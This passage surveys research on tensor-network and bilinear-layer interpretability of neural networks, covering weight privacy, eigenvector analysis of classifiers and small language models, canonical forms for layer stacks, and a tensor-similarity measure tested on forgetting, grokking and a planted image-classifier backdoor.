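The same research group has clearer results on privacy. In *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* (2024), Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues found that gradient training of ordinary feed-forward networks leaves patterns in the weights that reflect properties of the training data, including ones irrelevant to the task. An attacker who can read the weights may therefore learn more about the data than the model's answers reveal.

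The small tensors produced by training a tensor network may contain traces of the data, but gauge freedom allows them to be replaced with a canonical set that depends only on the function the network computes. Anyone who could query the model enough times could compute the same set, so publishing it reveals nothing beyond the model's behaviour. Canonical forms based on singular value decompositions are not quite sufficient, because they leave some choices open, such as signs. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues define a new canonical form for the MPS that fixes the remaining choices, and prove that it meets their conditions for protection against this leak. On medical records, it greatly reduced an attacker's chance of extracting information from the parameters.

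Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested the idea on their voice classifiers. They wanted to hide whether most speakers in the training data had an English or a Canadian accent, which is irrelevant to classifying them as women or men. They trained 250 neural networks for each of 13 mixtures of accents, and trained a simple attack model to predict the majority accent from a network's weights. The attack model was right almost every time, even when only 60% of the speakers had the majority accent.

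Rebuilding the networks as chains from their yes-or-no answers reduced the leak to roughly what an attacker could learn from the answers alone. The answers still leaked information because a classifier trained mostly on one accent makes different mistakes on the other. A canonical form retains this information by design, so Pareja Monturiol and colleagues inserted random orthogonal matrices and their inverses at the bonds. The attack on the parameters then did no better than guessing.

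This last result overstates the protection. Scrambling defeats attacks that read the chain's raw numbers, and it ensures that these numbers hold no information beyond what the outputs reveal. But the scrambled chain gives exactly the same outputs as before, so an attacker who has it can still run it and use those outputs in an attack.

### A medical model that leaks through its outputs

The distinction matters for medical models that are open to the public. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) attacked LORIS, a logistic regression model on a US government website that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. They reconstructed its coefficients from the website's outputs and correctly identified the group of patients used to train it.

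They then trained similar models, rebuilt them as chains and compared this defence with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training. To limit what the chains could learn, they rounded the original models' outputs to 0 or 1 before rebuilding the models. The attack scores are the share of correct guesses about whether each of six patient groups was in the training data, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who responded above a random patient who did not, measured on the largest group when it was part of the training data.

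| Model | Attack on outputs | Attack on parameters | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression with noise | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Chain rebuilt from logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Neural network with noise | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Chain rebuilt from neural network | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

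These rows use an intermediate level of noise, which gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. For neural networks, the chain protected the outputs slightly better than noise did and was slightly more accurate. For logistic regression, noise protected the continuous outputs better and reduced accuracy less. An attacker who knows that a chain imitates a logistic regression can also recover approximate coefficients from its outputs, which raises the attack score from 0.51 to 0.75. The chains have no formal guarantee against attacks on their outputs.

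Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also interpreted the rebuilt models by averaging over all features but one and measuring how the predicted score changed when that feature increased by one unit. For the chain rebuilt from a logistic regression, the results matched the original coefficients almost perfectly after rescaling. This confirms that the chain preserved each feature's overall influence, but the original model was already readable and had just 21 coefficients, while the chain has 168 parameters.

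The chain rebuilt from a neural network gave a similar pattern, apart from differences in scale. This result is more useful because a neural network has no coefficients to read, but there was no independent answer to check it against.

Fixing the cancer type produced separate results for each type without retraining. For pancreatic cancer, every feature had almost no influence, because none of the pancreatic patients in the training set had responded to treatment and the model could predict a very low probability of response for all of them. A doctor would want to know this before relying on the model, but finding it doesn't require a chain. In a logistic regression, a feature's effect on the probability is its coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so the effect also becomes very small for patients whose predicted probability is close to zero.

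## Reading a single bilinear layer from its weights

Tensorizing single weight matrices leaves a network's activation functions in place, but a bilinear layer has none. It applies two matrices, L and R, to the same input x, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and applies a third matrix, D, to the products:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as standard ones in small language models, so they are a realistic alternative.

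### One symmetric matrix per output

Multiplying out the brackets turns each output into a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For output a,

y_a = Σ_ij B_ij x_i x_j = xᵀBx, with B_ij = Σ_h D_ah L_hi R_hj

where h runs over the hidden units. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum B_ij + B_ji affects the output, and one can replace both entries with their average. This makes B symmetric, and only one symmetric matrix gives any particular function of this kind. Exchanging L and R, reordering the hidden units, or doubling a row of L while halving the same row of R changes the parameters but not B.

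For a 28×28 image, each output has 307,720 different products, too many to read one by one. An eigendecomposition organises them. It finds orthonormal patterns v_i, called eigenvectors, and real weights λ_i, called eigenvalues, such that

xᵀBx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)²

Each term measures how strongly the input matches a single pattern, squares the result, and adds it to the output or subtracts it, depending on the sign of λ_i. Keeping only the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest rank-k matrix, as truncation does with singular values.

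The simplest interesting case is the product x₁x₂. Its matrix B has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

One detector squares the sum of the inputs and the other squares their difference, with output weights of 1/4 and −1/4. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both squares are 1 and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the squares are 4 and 0, and the output is 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, the pair therefore acts as an AND gate, which neither detector does alone.

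The product of any two linear functions can likewise be written using at most two squares, as Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) note in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. A single hidden unit therefore contributes at most two eigenvectors, and longer lists of eigenvectors arise only when D combines several units.

### Why a ReLU layer has no such table

Sharkey (2023) proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. A ReLU layer can be written as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for the rest. Explaining the output requires explaining m(x), but the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer and see which units are on. A bilinear layer replaces m(x) with Lx, a linear function of the input.

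Sharkey concludes that a bilinear layer's output is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features, while in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. For example, if three inputs are each 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 only when all three are 1, and no sum of pairwise interactions can reproduce this. For real-valued inputs, adding interactions among three or more inputs isn't enough either, because a ReLU is not a polynomial.

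An exact description can instead list a separate linear map for every pattern of active units. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes these patterns as dividing the input space into polytopes. A layer with 100 units and at least as many inputs can have 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns.

Approximate descriptions are easier to obtain. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best fits a ReLU network when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For a one-hidden-layer network trained on MNIST, a quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs on artificial inputs that imitate the digits. Belrose and Rigg could then compute the quadratic's eigenvectors, as for a bilinear layer. By contrast, a bilinear layer's quadratic form is exact for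 every input and requires no assumption about the data.

Sharkey reported no experiments and left open how best to decompose the weights. More broadly, Sharkey hoped that researchers could study how a layer builds complicated features from simpler ones, instead of listing every feature a large network might represent.

### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg made the eigendecomposition their main tool in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). They extended the work with Oramas and Sharkey in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their image classifiers consist of a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear map to the ten classes. Each class therefore has its own matrix B, whose eigenvectors can be displayed as images.

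For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between the legs of trousers.

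Few eigenvectors matter for accuracy. In the earlier paper, the classifier had 300 dimensions and so up to 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only ten per digit lowered accuracy by less than one per cent. A person can look at the hundred images that remain, but not at 300,000 coefficients per class. Pearce and colleagues also found that the top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

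In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) replaced the ReLUs in a maze-solving agent's convolutional network with bilinear layers. In the final bilinear layer, each action had many nonzero eigenvalues, yet the agent still solved nearly all mazes with only one eigenvector per action. Keeping two eigenvectors per channel fully restored the agent's performance, but this result is less informative. Each channel is a product of two linear functions and has at most two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two removes nothing.

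The images also revealed overfitting. Without regularisation, the digit classifiers gave large weights to pixels near the border, which are almost always blank. Adding random noise during training removed these weights. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, it raised accuracy by only 0.29 points, from 98.05% to 98.34%, so test accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished the models trained with and without noise. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly disables units, had little effect on the patterns.

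The eigenvectors can also explain single predictions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly, because the classes' own negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 far less than they suppressed 6 and 8.

### Checking the patterns

Patterns that look sensible may still be a poor guide to what a model does, so Pearce and colleagues used a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The label of each MNIST image depends on whether it closely resembles one particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. A bilinear classifier trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the hidden target. Earlier solutions had combined several methods and needed the original data set.

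The comparison favors the bilinear model. The method doesn't work on the network in the original challenge, so it required training a new one. The rule also suits the decomposition unusually well, because a squared detector responds the same way to a pattern and its negative. The model also needed bias terms, which can be included by appending a constant 1 to the input. The products then also contain linear and constant terms, and the constant lets the model learn a threshold for its yes-or-no decision.

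Their other check was to make the classifier fail. They computed a mask that, when added to an image, activates one eigenvector of the digit 3 but not the nine other eigenvectors in the calculation. This separation is necessary because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. The mask is computed from the weights alone, without any training or runs of the model. The masks lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions of themselves did, and more images were misclassified as 3, even though the mask does not look like a 3.

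For a classifier trained without noise, a mask limited to the border was enough to make it fail. The mask used only pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images, where the eigenvectors had shown overfitting. The eigenvectors thus predicted a failure on images unlike the training data, which is good evidence that they describe real causes of the model's behaviour.

A similar attack works on ReLU networks through an approximation. Belrose and Rigg fitted a linear function to their network and removed that function's four most important directions from every image, which pushed the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten directions reduced accuracy to near chance, although people could still recognise the digits.

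### A negation circuit in a language model

In an image classifier, each class is an output that can be decomposed. A single-layer language model can be decomposed in a similar way, because its inputs and outputs are both tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* used such a model, trained on simple children's stories. For the output "swim", one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water in other settings, such as rain and baths. But the largest positive eigenvector combined two unrelated contexts, the words "love to" and putting on clothes. The clothing context fits "swim" as the beginning of "swimsuit".

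The middle layers of a deeper model have no such labels. For a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering and leaving the bilinear layers, then rewrote the weights in terms of the features the autoencoders found. The interactions come from the weights, but the features depend on the autoencoders and the text used to train them, so this part of the analysis does not use weights alone.

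The paper describes one circuit in detail and says it was cherry-picked. Its output feature raises the probability of positive words, such as "good" and "safe", after a negation. The strongest interactions pair a feature for negation with features that would otherwise promote negative words. Neither kind of feature has much effect on its own, so the circuit works like an AND gate.

Like a multiple of x₁x₂, it also has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue of nearly equal size (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector dominates. The correlation between this two-term description and the feature's actual activation was 0.66, which accounts for less than half of the variance, and it rose to 0.76 for large activations. The description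 therefore captures the main mechanism but leaves out much of the detail.

To see whether such simple circuits are common, they examined many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual activation, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The correlations were generally lower on the other inputs.

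The result also depended on how long the autoencoder was trained. In one series, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model was the same throughout, so whether its features appear simple depends partly on the autoencoder used to extract them.

### Bilinear autoencoders for ordinary models

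The same algebra can describe the activations of models that have no bilinear layers. A bilinear autoencoder learns quadratic features of an activation vector x and uses them to reconstruct all the products x_i x_j, whereas the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are single directions.

Quadratic features can capture shapes that single directions cannot. For example, (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is constant on any circle around the origin in the plane of v₁ and v₂, so one feature can represent a concept whose examples lie on a circle. A difference of two squares can detect one direction in the absence of another. But x and −x have the same products, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish them.

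*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies the method to one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each activation vector has 1,024 entries, which give about a million pairwise products, and the autoencoder reconstructs these from 16,384 features. Training doesn't require storing all these products, because the squared error can be computed from inner products between the features.

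They combined features that interact strongly, computed the eigenvectors of each combination, and plotted activations along the three most important ones. Across about 50 combinations, most concepts appeared as one or a few straight directions, but roughly half of the plots also showed curved or clustered structure. In one plot, the first digits of years formed a circle not centred on the origin.

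In their later paper, Dooms and colleagues used a 0.8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen 3.5 family to compare features made of a single square, sparse combinations of squares, and unrestricted quadratic features. The unrestricted features reconstructed the activations best and the single squares worst, so single directions miss some of the structure. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the sparse combinations. One combination placed uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separated uses of "in" before a time from those before a place.

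The unrestricted features, by contrast, usually needed nearly all dimensions. The low dimension of the sparse combinations therefore comes at least partly from the constraint the researchers imposed, not only from the language model.

Because the features are quadratic, researchers can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. Dooms and Gauderis found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points were over 99% similar as whole functions. Dooms and colleagues also compared individual features, using autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Overall similarity was above 90% when the penalties were close, but individual features agreed only 15–50%. The individual features that people inspect and name are thus much less reproducible than the function as a whole. Neither paper tested whether changing a feature alters the language model's behaviour in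 the expected way.

### Limits of the eigenvectors

Eigenvectors must be orthogonal, but the parts of a good explanation need not be. The function f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ from the introduction becomes

f = ((x₁ + √2·x₂ + x₃)² − (x₁ − √2·x₂ + x₃)²)/(4√2)

Both detectors mix x₂ with the other variables, which hides the simple description that x₂ switches x₁ + x₃ on and off. Here, factoring the difference of squares recovers x₂·(x₁ + x₃), but a function with more than two eigenvectors generally has no such factorisation. Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest relaxing it with dictionary learning.

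Orthogonality also depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring x₁ in units half as large makes the eigenvectors of the product x₁x₂ correspond to 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Pixels share a natural unit, but the digit classifiers' eigenvectors are computed after the learned embedding. The gauge freedom between the embedding and the bilinear layer can therefore change the displayed patterns without changing the classifier. Multiplying the embedding into L and R before the decomposition would remove this freedom.

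A single eigenvector can also have several meanings. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 represented strokes with different slopes in its positive and negative parts. *Weight-based Decomposition* predicts more mixing of this kind in language, where each input contains only a few of the possible words.

Digits and clothing are favourable cases because the objects are centred and the patterns can be viewed as images. Even the linear approximation to Belrose and Rigg's ReLU network had a recognisable 3 as its pattern for the digit 3, so readable patterns on MNIST do not require a bilinear layer.

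Layers that can be read exactly can also be less accurate. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, compared small two-layer networks. Bilinear layers matched SwiGLU, a common design that applies an activation to one of the two factors, on MNIST (97.8% each). On Fashion-MNIST they reached 84.6%, against 86.8% for SwiGLU. A modified activation closed most of this gap, and the weights trained with it had eigenvectors similar to those of the bilinear layers. But the layer's output is then no longer xᵀBx, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately.

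## Analysing and comparing stacks of bilinear layers

A single bilinear layer can only compute quadratic functions of its input. A stack of layers can compute far more complicated functions, but a matrix can no longer describe each output, so researchers can't analyse the stack by eigendecomposition. They have instead found ways to put a whole stack into a canonical form and to calculate the similarity of two networks from their weights alone.

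### From layers to a tree

Each layer multiplies weighted sums from the layer before it, so the degree doubles every time and reaches 2^L after L layers. For example, if the first layer computes f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and the second squares it, the output is

f² = x₁²x₂² + 2x₁x₂²x₃ + x₂²x₃²

Every term in the output of two stacked bilinear layers has degree 4. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and colleagues note that networks restricted to such high degrees generalise poorly, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree. They therefore append a constant 1 to the input. Multiplying a value by 1 passes it on unchanged, so a network with L layers can produce terms of every degree up to 2^L.

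A stack of bilinear layers, written as a tensor network, unfolds into the tree with repeated inputs described in the introduction. The tree for a three-layer network has eight leaves, with four copies of the first layer above them, then two of the second and one of the third. The copies of a layer share their weights, so a calculation for one copy applies to the others.

The tree is much smaller than the tensor it represents. If each layer has 256 values plus the constant, the full tensor for three layers has 257⁸ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) entries per class. The network stores each layer in two matrices with about 66,000 entries each.

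### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

Dooms and colleagues compute a canonical form for this tree with an algorithm named after its three steps: orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It adapts a standard singular value decomposition for trees to trees whose branches share weights. Before running it, they make every layer symmetric in its two inputs, as one does for the matrix B of a single layer.

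Orthogonalisation works through the layers from input to output. It arranges each layer as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then factors this matrix into R·Q, where the rows of Q are orthonormal. Q replaces the layer, and the next layer absorbs R twice because it takes two copies of its input. At the end, all the layers have orthonormal rows, and the final map to the classes has absorbed the R from the last layer.

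Diagonalisation works in the opposite direction. At each bond, it computes a table G with one row and one column per bond value. Each entry is an inner product measuring how similarly the rest of the tree uses two of these values. The orthonormal layers below a bond cancel out of this calculation, so G at each bond can be computed directly from G at the bond above it. The eigenvectors of G are the canonical features at that bond, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Truncation keeps the features with the largest singular values and removes the rest from the neighbouring layers.

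The algorithm has an error bound like the one for chains. An unfolded network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds. If truncation discards at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the sum of the squared singular values at every bond, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε. A three-layer network has 15 bonds, so keeping the error within 10% means discarding at most about 0.07% of the sum at each bond. A ten-layer network has 2,047 bonds, which lowers the limit to about 0.0005%. The bound applies to the tensor, which treats the copies of the input as independent. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

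Computation grows linearly with depth but with the fourth power of the width h. Memory grows with h³, and Dooms and colleagues expect it to be the main obstacle for wide networks. Storing a layer of width 256 takes about 17 million numbers, and one of width 4,096 would take 69 billion.

Analysing the whole tree can reveal structure that no single layer shows. Suppose a bond has three values. The first layer writes x₁x₂ to the first value and x₂x₃ to the second, and the next layer adds the squares of the second and third values. Each layer uses two of the three values, but they share only the second, so a bond dimension of 1 is enough.

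### A three-layer classifier for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale, added random noise, and trained a network with three bilinear layers of width 256 to about 85% accuracy. The usual normalisation for language models divides by a number computed from each input, so the result is no longer a polynomial. They used a single average instead, which they merged into the weights after training.

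Truncation removed about 70% of the network's bond dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop in accuracy. The loss even dipped at around 90%. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, which do more harm when only some of them remain.

The next table gives the effective dimension of each bond, which is low when a few large singular values dominate.

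| Bond | Each layer decomposed separately | Whole network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Between layers 2 and 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The first two values in the last column are so low because of the constant. Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers mostly add up their inputs, and the third layer does most of the multiplying of image features. When Dooms and colleagues leave the constant out, the effective dimension is about 14 at every bond, still far below the values for separate layers.

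A network that could compute polynomials of degree 8 has therefore learned something close to a quadratic function. The accuracies are consistent with this, since a network with a single bilinear layer is only 1.6 points less accurate, while a linear model reaches only 23%. The 90% figure is only a rough guide, though, because it depends on the units of the pixels. Doubling all pixel values and halving the weights applied to them leaves the predictions unchanged but increases the constant's share.

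### Tracing digits back to the pixels

Because the first two layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace directions in the third and last layer back to the pixels using only the linear part of the earlier layers. For each digit, the most important eigenvector gave an image that looks like a typical example of that digit. Other positive eigenvectors often correspond to a characteristic stroke. The negative ones are harder to interpret, but usually correspond to a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

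They also used these patterns to explain a single prediction, for a 3 that looked almost like a 9. The strongest positive contribution came from a feature of the digit 9, but many smaller negative contributions lowered the score for 9, and the model chose 3 by a small margin. An explanation that listed only the strongest feature would have pointed to the wrong digit, even though the features came from an exact decomposition.

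The tracing works because this network's early layers do very little multiplication. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions across several layers, which will be harder to interpret. The canonical form reduces the number of features at each bond, but it does not guarantee that a later feature depends on only a few earlier ones. In the SVHN network, connections were sparse in the first two layers and much denser in the third. One could look for features with sparser connections, but the singular value decomposition requires features to be orthogonal, which limits the choice.

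### The accuracy gap

Dooms and colleagues write in their abstract that bilinear stacks are as accurate as ordinary networks. Their own comparison on SVHN shows a gap at every depth:

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The difference is between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points. With three layers, the bilinear network makes about 15% more errors than the ReLU network, and a bilinear network needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. Longer training may not close the gap when data are limited. Dooms and colleagues found that it helped the ReLU networks but only sometimes helped the bilinear ones. These are small networks on one data set, so the gap could differ at a larger scale.

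### When a shorter description is a better one

Removing 70% of a network's dimensions shortens its description but may not make it any easier for people to understand. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) separate these two properties by measuring the length of an explanation in bits. Some of the bits describe the network's components and how they connect, and the rest relate those components to concepts that a person already has.

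In their example, a linear classifier maps 64 input features to two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. Written as a single 4×64 matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate paths for animals and colours takes 1,744 bits and is easier to explain, because each path classifies either animals or colours.

Describing a network's components in fewer bits doesn't always reduce the bits needed to interpret them. Gauderis and colleagues prove that a rewritten network has a shorter total description only if the bits saved on components outweigh any extra bits needed for interpretation. For example, a more compact network might use nonlinear components that are harder to match to familiar concepts. They can guarantee an improvement if their measure of compactness ranks networks in the same order as human difficulty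 does, but whether a given measure does so has to be tested. They see tensor networks as a promising way to automate the search for shorter descriptions and leave this to future work. Truncating the SVHN network reduces the bits needed to describe its components, but nobody has measured how it affects the bits needed to interpret them.

### Measuring the similarity of two networks

Before explaining how two networks differ, one has to know whether they differ at all. Comparing their weights directly is unreliable, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights and leaves the function the same. Comparing their outputs covers only the inputs that someone thought to test. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid both problems for bilinear networks by comparing the whole tensors A and B that the networks represent:

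similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tensors, so it lies between −1 and 1.

The tensors are too large to write out, but one can compute their inner product layer by layer. The calculation carries a table G with one row for each hidden value of the first network and one column for each hidden value of the second. Each entry is the inner product of the tensors that produce these two values. G starts as the identity matrix, since at the input each variable matches only itself. If the next layer has the matrices L, R and D in one network and L′, R′ and D′ in the other, the new table is

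D · [(L G L′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G R′ᵀ) + (L G R′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G L′ᵀ)] · D′ᵀ

After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal gives the inner product, up to a constant factor that cancels in the similarity. Each extra layer doubles the number of leaves in the tree but adds only one step to the calculation.

The second term in the brackets makes each layer symmetric in its two inputs, like the matrix B of a single layer. Without this term, a network that computes x₁·x₂ and one that computes x₂·x₁ would have a similarity of 0, because the only nonzero entry is at position (1,2) in one tensor and at (2,1) in the other. The two tensors differ only in their antisymmetric parts, which have ½ in one position and −½ in the other and don't affect the output. The second term removes these parts, which makes the tensors identical and raises their similarity to 1.

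Fully symmetric tensors correspond one to one to polynomials. After Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove the parts of each network's tensor that are not fully symmetric, the similarity between two networks is therefore 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Scaling a classifier's scores in this way changes how confident its predictions are but not which class scores highest.

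### Limits of the guarantee in deep stacks

This guarantee holds in full for a single bilinear layer. In a deeper stack, removing everything that doesn't affect the function would require averaging over all orders of the leaves (40,320 for three layers), which would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation feasible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to scale, but networks with the same function can score below 1.

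The score is even 0 for the two trees from the introduction, which compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ by pairing the variables differently. Neither product in the first layer of one tree matches a product in the first layer of the other, so every entry of G is 0 after the first layer and remains 0 after the second. A low score between two deep networks therefore does not prove that they behave differently.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also connect the score to behaviour. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average agreement between two networks' outputs equals an inner product of their tensors, provided that it includes some extra terms. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, the average of their product is

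2·⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)·tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The functions x₁² and x₂² have no entries in common, so their plain similarity is 0. With the extra term it is ⅓, because x₁²x₂² averages 1 and x₁⁴ averages 3. The term accounts for the fact that neither function is ever negative.

In a deep stack, the extra terms can connect leaves on different branches, and the layer-by-layer formula above omits them. The formula's result can then be far from the networks' agreement on Gaussian inputs, as it is for the two networks that compute x₁x₂x₃x₄.

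Real data are rarely Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts agreement on other inputs. They trained single-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drew the numbers from nine distributions, and compared pairs of networks from different stages of training. The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the last number was always −10 and almost never the answer, so many weights had no effect on the outputs that mattered. Much of the test compared networks that had not solved the task. For six of the nine distributions, accuracy never got far beyond 50%, because a bilinear layer without a constant can't distinguish x from −x.

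### Forgetting a digit and planting a backdoor

Three of the four main experiments use a single bilinear layer, for which the guarantee holds in both directions. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the SVHN digits 0 to 4 and added the other digits one at a time. They then kept training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s, and put them back.

Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. It can also be computed for a single class, using only that class's slice of the tensor. The slice for 9 was similar in all the stages without 9s, including the one after the 9s were removed, and nearly orthogonal to the slice in the stages with 9s. Comparing outputs or weight matrices showed the same change much more weakly.

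For a stricter test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a second network from different random starting weights. They subtracted its tensor before it learned the 9s from its tensor afterwards. The difference represents what the second network learned about 9s, and the similarity between this difference and the first network rose and fell as the first network learned, forgot and relearned the digit. This result shows the advantage of comparing the networks' functions rather than their weights.

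For the backdoor experiment, they continued training an SVHN network after adding a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with the diamond. Its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. The scores below are the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase of training, before or after the diamonds were added, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different phases. A higher score means the two phases are more clearly separated.

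| What is compared | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images, but it does need a trusted earlier version of the network, and a lower similarity shows only that the function has changed, which harmless training could also cause. Choosing the slice for 9 in advance assumes that one knows the attacker's target. Otherwise one would have to examine all ten slices, and the backdoor also affected the slice for 4.

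### Modular addition and a small language model

The third experiment follows a network as it learns to add two numbers modulo 113, which means outputting the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these, and much later its accuracy on the rest jumped from chance to perfect, a pattern known as grokking.

Earlier research had worked out how networks solve this task. They represent each number as an angle, at several frequencies, and add the angles with formulas such as

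cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Each term is a product of one value from each number, so a single bilinear layer can compute it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found three phases in the tensor similarities: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after reaching perfect accuracy, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. The similarities therefore showed a change that accuracy did not, but recognising it as a change of frequencies requires knowing the algorithm.

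The last experiment applies the method to a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters. Ordinary attention uses softmax, a nonlinear function, to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This model replaces softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree 5. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the model on about 4 billion tokens of text and compared 101 checkpoints.

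Comparisons of outputs, internal activations and weight matrices separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them. The model's predictions of common short phrases also kept changing for most of training, which suggests that at least some of the transitions are real changes in behaviour. But unlike the other three experiments, this one had no known change to check the phases against. Two-layer networks that compute the same function in different ways can also have low tensor similarity.

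### Which inputs should count

An average over all possible inputs may be unsuitable for language. The model in the last experiment reads up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, so there are about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ possible full-length sequences, and almost none are meaningful text. Most of the measured difference between two language models could therefore come from how they respond to random strings. Gaussian inputs are even less realistic, because they mix all the tokens at every position.

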